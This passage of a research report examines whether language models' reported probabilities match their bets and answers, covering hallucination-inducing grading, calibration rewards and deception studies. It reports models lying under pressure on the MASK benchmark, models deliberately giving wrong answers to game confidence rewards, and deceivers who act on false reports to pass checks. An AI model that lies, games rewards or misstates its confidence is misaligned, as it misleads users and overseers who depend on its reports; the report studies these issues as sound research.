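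Whether a model's decisions count as consistent with its reports also depends on the measure. Under the stated payoffs, a model that reports 60% and turns down a bet at 2:1 odds is acting irrationally given its report, as in the earlier example. But if it always turns down such bets below 70%, a fitted threshold will classify its decisions perfectly, and both Barkan and colleagues' method and Smolin and Wilder's predictions will show a good fit. Measures that let the data choose the threshold are better for finding out whether a report contains the model's information, while stated payoffs are better for finding out whether the model acts on that information as instructed.

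Asking in separate conversations makes a good fit harder to achieve, because the model may reach a different belief each time it reasons. Smolin and Wilder tested this by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case and then answer all 16 prompts from that reasoning. Answers based on the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers to the same case based on different reasoning. Barkan and colleagues avoid this source of mismatch by using a single reply, which is a reason to expect a better fit even from the same model.

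### Whether seeing the price explains the bets

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the models saw the market price only when they placed the bet, which could make a consistent model look inconsistent. A sensible forecaster who learns that a market disagrees with her will often move her estimate towards the market's price, and her bet should then no longer match her earlier report.

We can work out how much of the result this explains. Suppose a model reports 60% and then sees a price of 45.4 cents. If it keeps its belief, its best stake under logarithmic utility is $26.70 on "yes". If it moves halfway to the price, its belief becomes 52.7% and its best stake falls to $13.40. If it moves all the way, it has no reason to bet. In general, a model that keeps a share w of its original disagreement with the market has a new belief of

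c + w × (p − c).

When w is between 0 and 1, the adjusted belief is on the same side of the price as the original belief p. Moving part of the way to the price therefore reduces the best stake under logarithmic utility but never switches the bet to the other side. Under linear utility, the stake stays the same, since the model should still put all $100 on "yes".

Both of Pal and colleagues' main results are therefore hard to explain in this way. Many bets were on the opposite side from the report. Also, a model that moved part of the way would place a logarithmic bet between zero and the original best stake, so it would be closer to that stake than a model that never bet. Most of the models were further from it than a model that never bet.

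A model's estimate may vary between conversations, as people's beliefs did in the laboratory games, and this could put some bets on the wrong side. But two estimates drawn independently from the same range of plausible values fall on the same side of the price at least half the time, so variation alone cannot explain why the GPT models often bet against their reports more than half the time. The models also tended to back the same side whether the prompt specified linear or logarithmic utility, with a correlation of around 90%. Something about the betting prompt seems to have pushed their choices in a consistent direction.

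The worked example in that prompt may partly explain the contradictions. For the question about AI companies' revenue, the price was 45.4% and the example described someone who believed 55.4% and therefore bet on "yes". A model that used the example's belief instead of its own would bet on "yes" even if it had earlier reported a probability of 10%. If it did so on every question, and its reports were below the price on 60% of them, its bets would contradict its reports 60% of the time. Pal and colleagues did not vary the example, so this explanation is untested.

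Seeing a price can also move a model's estimate past that price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models market data along with other sources and found that most of their forecasts stayed close to the market's. But when market prices implied that an event was nearly certain and it later happened, the models tended to give it a lower probability than the market did. Suppose a model reports 99% without seeing a price, then lowers its estimate to 90% after seeing a price of 95 cents. Its estimate is now below the price, so it should bet on "no" rather than "yes". This could explain some reversals at extreme prices, but not why a model that reported 10% would bet on "yes" at 45.4 cents.

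Models also do not always follow a market price that they can see. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but bet against it 58% of the time, and was the only one of four agents to lose money overall. Betting against the market is the best action for an agent that sincerely disagrees with the price by enough, so it does not by itself show a mismatch. The size of the stakes is more revealing, because the stake that maximises expected log wealth depends largely on how far the agent's probability is from the market's. Grok's stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence but only 0.13 with its estimated advantage over the market.

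Pal and colleagues' prompt told the model to form its own estimate before betting, but the researchers compared the bet with the probability from the earlier conversation. Comparing the bet with the new estimate would be a more direct check. If they match, the model acted on its belief at the time, and the mismatch is between its two estimates. Otherwise, the model failed to act on a number it had just worked out. Researchers could also show the price when they first ask for a probability, and put the worked example below the price for half of the questions. If the contradictions then became rare, the differences between the prompts would explain most of the original result.

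## Language models under different rewards for guessing and confidence

The studies in the last section compared a model's decisions with its reported probabilities. Other researchers vary the reward and observe how the model's answers and stated confidence change. They can describe a scoring system in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Developers can also use the scoring system in training, where a program grades the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. This can change the model's answers even if no prompt mentions the score.

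### When guessing pays

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an agent's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so the agent should answer whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer containing errors.

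They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected value of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. This is the bet from the start of the report with the gain fixed at 1 point and the loss adjusted to set the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so an error loses 3 points, and the agent's belief in its best candidate is 0.6. A guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the agent should say "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.5, an error loses 1 point and the same guess is worth 0.2, so the agent should answer, although its belief is still 0.6. An agent may therefore say "I don't know" when it has some idea of the answer, or answer when it is unsure.

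Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers can check this without asking the model for a probability, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

### How much the grading explains

Grading cannot be the original source of all these errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. For example, a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. According to the later paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The grading argument is about why further training does not teach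 the model to abstain.

The argument also depends on developers building or selecting models to do well on public tests, because a test measures a finished model and does not change it. Scoring affects the model more directly when developers use right-or-wrong scores as the training reward, as they commonly do to improve reasoning.

Announcing a penalty may not change a model's behaviour much. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. In the experiments described in the last section, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Models answered nearly every question despite severe penalties. A model that learned to guess in training might keep guessing whatever the prompt says, so these results don't refute the grading argument. But they do mean that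 rewriting a test's instructions may not be enough to stop the guessing.

A penalty also cannot correct a sincere but mistaken belief. If a model assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right when only half of them are, it will keep answering at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 1 point per question. An observer who sees only the wrong answers cannot tell this model from one that guesses despite low confidence.

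Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every response. A biography can contain one error or ten, and a model can answer "sometime in autumn" when it is unsure of the date. A test that accepts only an exact date discourages such partial answers.

### How often current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers and launched with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. All but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The main score runs from −100 to 100, and the published figures fit the formula of the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Under that formula, a model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

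The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, to measure how often the model guesses when it does not know the answer. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

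These large differences do not necessarily reflect differences in knowledge or honesty. For example, a model with well-calibrated beliefs might face 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on another 30 and 10% on the last 20. The table shows its average results if it answers only when its chance of being right is above a given threshold.

| Answers when its belief is above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Score |
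|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| 50% | 63 | 17 | 20 | 46% | 46 |
| 75% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 40 |

The model has the same beliefs in every row. The 50% threshold gives the best score, although the model answers wrongly, rather than declining, on nearly half of the questions it doesn't get right. Real models show a similar pattern. Gemini 4 Argon got 48% of the questions right and scored 46. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a far higher hallucination rate, implying it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. The lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question.

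A model's tendency to guess can also change much more than its knowledge does. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. We would expect this if the new model declined questions on which its predecessor had guessed poorly. The result fits the idea that developers can train models to abstain, but it does not test the grading argument, because OpenAI may have changed many other things at the same time.

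### Why a guess is not a false report

Suppose a model gives one answer a 30% chance of being right and every other answer less. If errors carry no penalty, it should give the 30% answer, because that answer has the highest expected score. Giving the answer is an action and doesn't state a probability. If someone then asks how sure the model is and it replies "30%", that is a sincere report. To show that the model had misreported its belief, a researcher would need a separate report, such as a claim to be 95% sure, and evidence that the model's belief was different.

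A model that gives a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience may therefore have believed the answer was 80% likely to be right and been unlucky, or it may have been sincerely overconfident. It may also have believed the answer was only 20% likely to be right and given it anyway because its training rewarded guessing. Only in this last case was answering a bad bet under the test's scoring, given what the model believed, and even then the model may not have misstated its belief.

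The wording of the answer still matters. A user who asks an ordinary question may take "He was born on 30 September" to mean that the model knows the date, and so be badly misled by an answer that would be a sensible guess in an exam. The error rate alone does not show what the model said about its confidence or what the user had asked for.

### Training models to report their confidence

To get a probability as well as an answer, developers can reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q after each answer. Its reward was 1 point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

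1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best report is q = p, which earns p² in expectation. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the most likely answer. If the candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, giving them with honest confidence earns an expected 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively. Giving the most likely answer but claiming to be 80% sure earns 0.16. The payments are the same as in Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, but here one model both chooses the answer and forecasts its success.

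Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs during training so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence.

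| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was 72.7% with the rule and 72.9% without it. On unfamiliar tests, the model was still poorly calibrated, though much better than after ordinary training.

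The model rewarded only for right answers got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other tests, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. The two figures would match like this if the model claimed to be almost 100% sure of every answer. Its confidence had no effect on its reward, so it gained nothing in training by exaggerating that confidence.

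Better calibration does not prove that the scoring rule made the model more sincere, because the model may have learned to predict its own mistakes instead of revealing a belief it already had. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge the answers, and it reached a calibration error of 0.07, so an outside observer could learn to forecast the mistakes nearly as well as the model itself. The same doubt applies to partisans who were paid for correct answers.

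The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. When the researchers asked the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the model trained with the scoring rule from doing this analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still much lower than the other model's.

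Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, also found that telling models to be calibrated was not enough. He tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and their calibration errors ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 figure is probably too high. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, although most of the questions resolved to "no". When it stated at least 90%, the event happened only about a third of the time, but only about 28% of its yes-or-no answers were wrong. It must often have answered "no" while giving a high number, presumably its confidence in that answer. If so, it was overconfident by about 24 percentage points in this range, not the 62 that Nel reports.

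### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A scoring rule can make honest confidence optimal and still encourage bad answers. If a model is rewarded only for accurate confidence, it can give an answer it knows is wrong, report 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). The table compares five rewards for a model whose best candidate answer has a 40% chance of being right. Under each reward, giving a known wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

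| Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Expected reward for the best answer with honest confidence | Better than a known wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.16 | Yes |
| 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | −0.08 | No |
| 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | −0.27 | No |
| q | q + ln(1 − q) | 0.09 | Yes |

The logarithmic rule in the fourth row is strictly proper, so a model that gives its best answer should report its true confidence of 40%. But the logarithmic penalty then averages 0.67 points, more than the 0.40 points the model expects to gain for being right. It does better to give a wrong answer on purpose unless its best candidate has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 point to 3 lowers that threshold to about 13%. No finite bonus lowers it to zero, because the logarithmic penalty for a right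 answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches zero.

Tan and colleagues give a simple test for proper rules of this kind. A right answer stated with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. Otherwise, a model with only a small chance of being right can earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The rule in the last row of the table passes this test even though it includes a logarithm, because the logarithm applies only to wrong answers.

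They also prove that the rewards that pass are mixtures of Kalai and colleagues' quizzes with different thresholds, plus a fixed bonus that may be zero. Stating a confidence of 60% amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 60% and abstaining in the rest. Damani and colleagues' reward gives a quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so quizzes with lower thresholds count for more.

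Tan and colleagues report that, on realistic sets of questions, models can learn to give wrong answers selectively under rewards that fail the test, while rewards that pass it resist this behaviour. Such a model may still report its confidence honestly, in which case it will impress an observer who checks only calibration, even though its accuracy alone understates what it knows.

Rewards that pass the test can still push an imperfectly trained model in different directions. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the squared-error reward takes away 0.04 points whether the model says 30% or 70%. The reward in the last row takes away about 0.03 for saying 30% and 0.06 for saying 70%, so it favours underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to show the biases expected from such calculations.

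Other researchers have extended the method to more detailed reports. *RL-ARC* (2026) rewards confidence in the model's reasoning as well as in its answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to consider a range of possible answers instead of only the most likely one.

### Wagers in a fictional currency

Researchers can also offer a reward in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In some runs, the three predictors only answered "yes" or "no". In others, they began with 1,000,000 units of a made-up currency called LLMCoin and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, at even odds. The prompt told them to finish with as much LLMCoin as possible.

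The models were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they did not. With only nine runs in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose 12 percentage points from the first round to the last in the betting runs and 3 points in the others. But the betting runs started 4 points lower, which accounts for part of their larger gain.

The stakes were more informative.

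| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Timing may explain some of this pattern. The models' average bankroll grew from 1 million to 4.3 million before the last round, so they could place larger bets as their predictions improved. But timing can't explain all of it, because even in the last round they were right only 87% of the time on average, compared with 98.8% for the largest bets.

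A stake is not a stated probability. As with the market bets in the last section, the expected profit is proportional to the stake, so a risk-neutral agent should stake the maximum on the predictions it is most confident in until it runs out of coins, and the minimum on the rest. In the first round, it would stake about 100,000 coins on each of ten predictions and one coin on each of the other 140. Over all nine runs, this strategy would produce more than 350 bets at or near the maximum, but the models made only 170 bets above 40,000. They may have been avoiding risk or treating the stake as a rough scale of confidence. Todasco suggests that future experiments ask for probabilities and reward them with a proper scoring rule, which would allow a direct comparison with the models' unrewarded reports.

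## Telling strategic misreporting from error

An honest weather service could forecast a 20% chance of rain on days when it rains 5% of the time, an honest player could act against her own forecast, and an honest model could bet against the probability it reported. To call a report strategic, an observer needs evidence beyond such a mismatch that the agent believed something else at the time and misreported that belief for gain. To call it deceptive, the observer needs evidence that the agent wanted someone to form a false belief.

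### Signs of a strategic report

Observers can look for patterns that a strategic agent would produce more often than an honest one, but each pattern also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The error favours the agent | A fixed habit, or wishful thinking | Reverse the agent's interest, and offer a private bet |
| The error grows with the stake | Larger stakes strengthen wishful thinking or come with harder cases | Set the stake at random, after the agent has formed its belief |
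| The error shrinks when accuracy pays | The money makes the agent think harder | Give unpaid agents the same time and encouragement |
| The error shrinks when the audience leaves | The agent takes the question differently in private | Keep the task the same and change only who sees the answer |
| Actions use information that the report leaves out | Rounding or noise in the report | Ask for finer reports, average several, and repeat the test without the motive |

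An estate agent who values her clients' houses at 10% more than they sell for may simply overvalue every house. To check, a researcher could ask her to value houses for buyers, who want a low figure. If she values those houses too low, a habit of overvaluing houses can't be the reason. But she may still be sincere, because people can talk themselves into believing whatever suits their client. To test this, the researcher could let her bet her own money on the sale prices, without her clients' knowledge. If she values a house at £500,000 and bets that it will sell for less than £450,000, she probably did not believe her valuation. If her bets match her valuations, wishful thinking is the better explanation.

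Payment for accuracy is a weaker test because it can change how hard people think as well as how honest they are, as the surveys of partisans showed. The sufficiency test detects the last sign in the table. If an agent's reports leave out more information when it has a motive than when it has none, rounding alone can't explain the difference.

### How much one mismatch proves

Suppose 10% of agents are strategic, and a mismatch that favours the agent appears in 80% of strategic agents and 20% of the others. Of 1,000 agents, 80 of the 100 strategic ones and 180 of the 900 others will show the mismatch. So only 80 of the 260 agents that show it, or about 31%, are strategic.

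The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that the agent is strategic start at 1 to 9. A mismatch is four times as common among strategic agents, so it multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 9. If the tests are independent, each further mismatch multiplies the odds by 4. A test without a mismatch divides them by 4, so one result of each kind leaves the probability at 10%.

Tests are independent here if, for a given kind of agent, knowing one result doesn't help predict the next. Tests often aren't independent. For example, an honest agent who misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it every time. The table shows how the probability changes after several mismatches in a row.

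| Mismatches in a row | Independent tests | Some honest agents have a fixed bias | Every agent repeats its first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 44% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 47% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 47% | 31% |

In the third column, 10% of honest agents have a fixed bias and show the mismatch every time, while the rest show it one time in nine by chance. Of the strategic agents, 80% always misreport and the others never do. Repeating the test rules out the honest agents who erred by chance, but leaves the 90 with the fixed bias alongside the 80 strategic agents who always misreport. The probability that an agent who keeps showing the mismatch is strategic therefore can't rise above 80/170, or 47%.

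A different test can provide more evidence than repeating the same one. Suppose that 60% of strategic agents, but only 2% of others, switch the direction of their error when their interest reverses. Observing one such switch multiplies the odds that an agent is strategic by 30, which raises a 10% probability to 77%.

All these results depend on the starting figures. If 1% of agents are strategic, the first mismatch raises the probability that an agent is strategic to only 4%. The mismatch rate among honest agents also needs measuring, since people in the laboratory games often acted against their stated beliefs even though they had little reason to mislead anyone.

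### Changing what a lie is worth

Experimenters can largely rule out honest error by telling the subject the truth. Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) did this with a two-player game. The sender knows what options A and B pay each player, and tells the receiver, who doesn't know, which option will earn the receiver more. The receiver then chooses one. B always pays the sender more and the receiver less, so a sender who recommends B is lying. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in a paper also called *Deception*, give the results.

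| Treatment | Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| 2 | $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Between the second and third treatments, the sender's gain rose from $1 to $10 while the receiver's loss stayed the same, and the share of senders who lied tripled. Wishful thinking about which option was better for the receiver can't explain the increase, because the senders could see the payoffs.

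The last column comes from a control in which one player chose between A and B and the other had no say. The choice took effect 80% of the time, to match the share of receivers who followed the sender's message. Many more people took the money than lied for it. A motive alone is therefore weak evidence of lying, since some people who would take money at a stranger's expense will not lie to get it.

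Battigalli and colleagues explain the differences between treatments by guilt, which grows with the gap between what the receiver expected and what the receiver gets. In their theory, a sender lies if her sensitivity to guilt is below

gain from lying / extra disappointment caused by the lie.

Suppose the receiver expected $8. The receiver's disappointment is then 3 after getting $5, 2 after getting $6, and 0 after getting $15. The lie causes 1 extra unit of disappointment in the first treatment and 3 in the other two, so the three thresholds are 1, 1/3 and 10/3. Lies should be rarest in the second treatment and most common in the third, which is what Gneezy found.

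The theory also allows for people who lie freely where nobody expects the truth. Battigalli and colleagues cite the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who wrote that he never lies outside poker but lied to an opponent about the cards he had just held. An observer who used how often he lies at poker to judge his tax return would start with the wrong estimate of how likely he is to lie on it.

### True messages that senders expect to mislead

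In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) repeated the game in Germany with 570 people and the same payoffs in euros. After sending a message, each sender also said which option they expected the receiver to choose.

| Sender's message and expectation | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False message | 44% | 35% | 59% |
| True message, expecting the receiver to choose A | 31% | 36% | 9% |
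| True message, expecting the receiver to choose B | 25% | 28% | 32% |

In the third treatment, 41% of senders told the truth, but most of them expected the receiver to disbelieve the message and pick the option that paid the sender €10 more. Sutter counts these senders as deceivers, which raises the overall rate of deception by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Comparing their messages with their beliefs would not reveal the deception, because the two match, so the evidence of intent is how they expected the receiver to respond.

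Sutter considers three innocent explanations. The senders may tell the truth on principle, whatever they expect. They may want to help the receiver but fear that the receiver will misread them. Or they may expect the receiver to pick B regardless of the message. To learn the senders' reasons, he had another 342 people play in teams of two or three and filmed the senders' discussions. Of the 37 teams that told the truth and expected the receivers to choose B, 34 said openly that they would earn more because the receivers would not believe them. The other three wanted to avoid lying.

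This is unusually direct evidence of intent, but it comes from teams. Sutter found that teams used the tactic more often than individuals, so a smaller share of the individual truth-tellers may have been using it. The tactic also depends on the receiver having only two options, because a receiver who disbelieves the message then has only one other choice.

Senders who told the truth and hoped to be disbelieved usually got the lower payoff, because about 72% of individual receivers followed the message. An observer who looked only at the message and the money would have mistaken such a sender for an honest person making a sacrifice. *Lying and deception in games* points out that lies need not deceive either, and that nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores the message.

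### Removing the audience

Removing the audience should stop people from misreporting to impress it, but it should increase misreporting by people who fear exposure.

van de Ven and Villeval (2015), in *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, added an observer to Gneezy's game who shared the sender's interests. Senders lied about as often when the observer learned who they were, when the observer could write to them, and when the observer could reveal the lie to the receiver. An error that does not respond to an audience may therefore still be deliberate.

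Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) had subjects roll a die in private and report a number that determined their pay. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should follow the known odds. If a third of subjects claim the best-paying number when only a sixth should have rolled it, about 20% must be people who would claim it whatever they rolled. They estimate that about a fifth of people lied to get the highest payoff, another 20% lied without claiming the highest payoff, and 39% stayed honest. Lying increased slightly when the procedure also hid people's identities from the experimenters.

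A design like this can supply the starting percentage for the Bayesian calculation, but it can't identify the liars. The partial liars also show that a strategic report isn't always the most profitable one, perhaps because a modest exaggeration looks more believable.

### Language models under pressure

A researcher can ask a language model the same question with and without a motive to answer falsely. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 examples, each about a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutrally what the model thinks is true.

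They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no stable belief. They count a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. This excludes sincere mistakes about the facts.

Among ten prominent models of the time, the lie rate ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often. Other language models classified the answers, and their classifications matched human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

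Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker doesn't believe and intends the listener to believe. But they built the intent into the examples and did not test for it. As a check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This shows that the model could usually recognise its statement as false once the pressure was gone, but not why it made the statement.

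A model may also misreport its belief out of obedience. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories explicitly request a position that contradicts the model's belief, as do about half of those on disinformation. A model that complies may be acting like a speechwriter whose employer knows the speech is false. The audience would still be misled, but the motive would be the employer's. Consistent with this, adding an instruction to be honest reduced lying by 12 percentage points in one small Llama model and 9 points in another. A useful control would pair each prompt with one in which the same employer benefits from the truth.

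Many later models lie much less on this test. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the share of examples without a lie ranges from about 42% to 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports Anthropic's spring 2026 figures of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Opus 4.6. But the improvement is uneven. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) reports that, of seven newer models tested, two were far more honest than the old trend predicted and several were on or below it.

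The trend can also reverse within one company. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It is more likely than they are to follow an instruction to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Gneezy's senders also lied more when the lie did less damage. The system card's finding fits a model that obeys within limits better than one pursuing its own aim.

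The scores need careful interpretation because they count evasive answers and cases without a stable belief as not lying. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model with a score of 96% and 30% of its responses in this category stated its belief in only 66% of cases, and about 6% of its committed answers were lies. *Smarter models lie less* objects that models can raise their score by becoming more evasive or less consistent. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its researchers replied that a model that always evades tells no outright lies, so a lie rate of zero is correct.

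### Advisers with a bias

In MASK, the pressure comes from a story, but a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gives the adviser an exact motive. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a used car, with every value equally likely. The client reads the adviser's message and chooses an action, such as how much to offer. The client wants the action to equal the true number, while the adviser wants it to be higher by an amount b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the client's action and the action they prefer. Sending a message adds nothing to either loss, and the client can't check whether it's true.

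Exact honesty is unstable. If b is 0.12 and the client believes every message, an adviser who sees 0.50 will say 0.62. A client who expects this will subtract 0.12, which gives the adviser a reason to add more.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at t. The client responds with the middle of the range, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". An adviser who sees exactly t must like both responses equally, or advisers near the line would use the wrong word. Her preferred action, t + b, must therefore be halfway between them:

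t + b = t/2 + 1/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

At b = 0.12, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.26. "Low" covers only about a quarter of the values because the adviser is always tempted to say "high". For the same reason, when there are more ranges, each must be longer than the one below it by 4b. Three ranges at b = 0.12 would total more than 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44, which doesn't fit between 0 and 1, so two is the maximum. At b = 0.01, there is room for seven.

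In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the adviser's position and collected 39,569 messages. The prompts stated the true number, b and the payoffs. All of the models revealed much more than the theory allows. They usually reported the true number plus b, so when b was 0.12, they reported 0.50 as 0.62. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of this sum.

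This looks like strategic misreporting by two of the signs in the table, because the error favours the adviser and grows exactly in step with the adviser's interest. But a number given without explanation can be a claim about the true value or a recommendation of what to do. If 0.62 is a recommendation, it is just the action the adviser prefers.

The extra 0.12 misleads a client who takes the number at face value and so chooses 0.62, as the adviser wants. A client who has learned the pattern will subtract 0.12 and lose nothing, and the researchers scored the messages against this second kind of client. To learn which kind the models were writing for, someone would need to prompt them to predict the client's action, as Sutter had his senders do.

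Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference to how much they revealed. They were never vague, and inability does not fully explain why. When the prompt gave the right number of ranges, the four models designed to reason at length stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and b. The other four almost never did. But vagueness would have lost them points. Against a client who knows the pattern, an adviser who reveals everything loses b² on average, or 0.0144 at b = 0.12, while one who uses the two ranges loses 0.0496. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do not show what these models would do where vagueness earns more points.

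Their first analysis also produced a false result. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct division into seven ranges in 80% of its messages, but the program that interpreted the messages recorded only two ranges. The researchers corrected this and added a check that reads the stated ranges directly from the text. An observer should rule out measurement error before attributing a mismatch to an agent's intentions.

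### Deceivers who act on their false reports

All these methods look for a difference between an agent's reports and its actions, or between its behaviour in different situations. A careful deceiver can remove that difference, and Yamin and colleagues concede that such an agent can pass their tests.

Suppose an adviser believes a project has a 30% chance of success but earns a $10 bonus for saying 60%. The client checks her report by offering her a ticket that pays $1 if the project succeeds, at a random price between 0 and $1. If she buys at every price up to 60 cents, her actions match her report. By the formula for the ticket scheme, this costs her an average of 0.3²/2 of a dollar, or 4.5 cents, so she keeps nearly all of her bonus. The ticket would have to pay more than about $222 before her expected loss exceeded the bonus.

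Real stakes help distinguish strategic misreporting from error because an agent that pretends to be mistaken must give up something it values to keep up the pretence. They do not help if the agent doesn't value what is at stake, and it is hard to establish whether a language model values the points it plays for. High stakes can also make honest agents more cautious, so the observer needs to know how honest agents behave at the same stakes.

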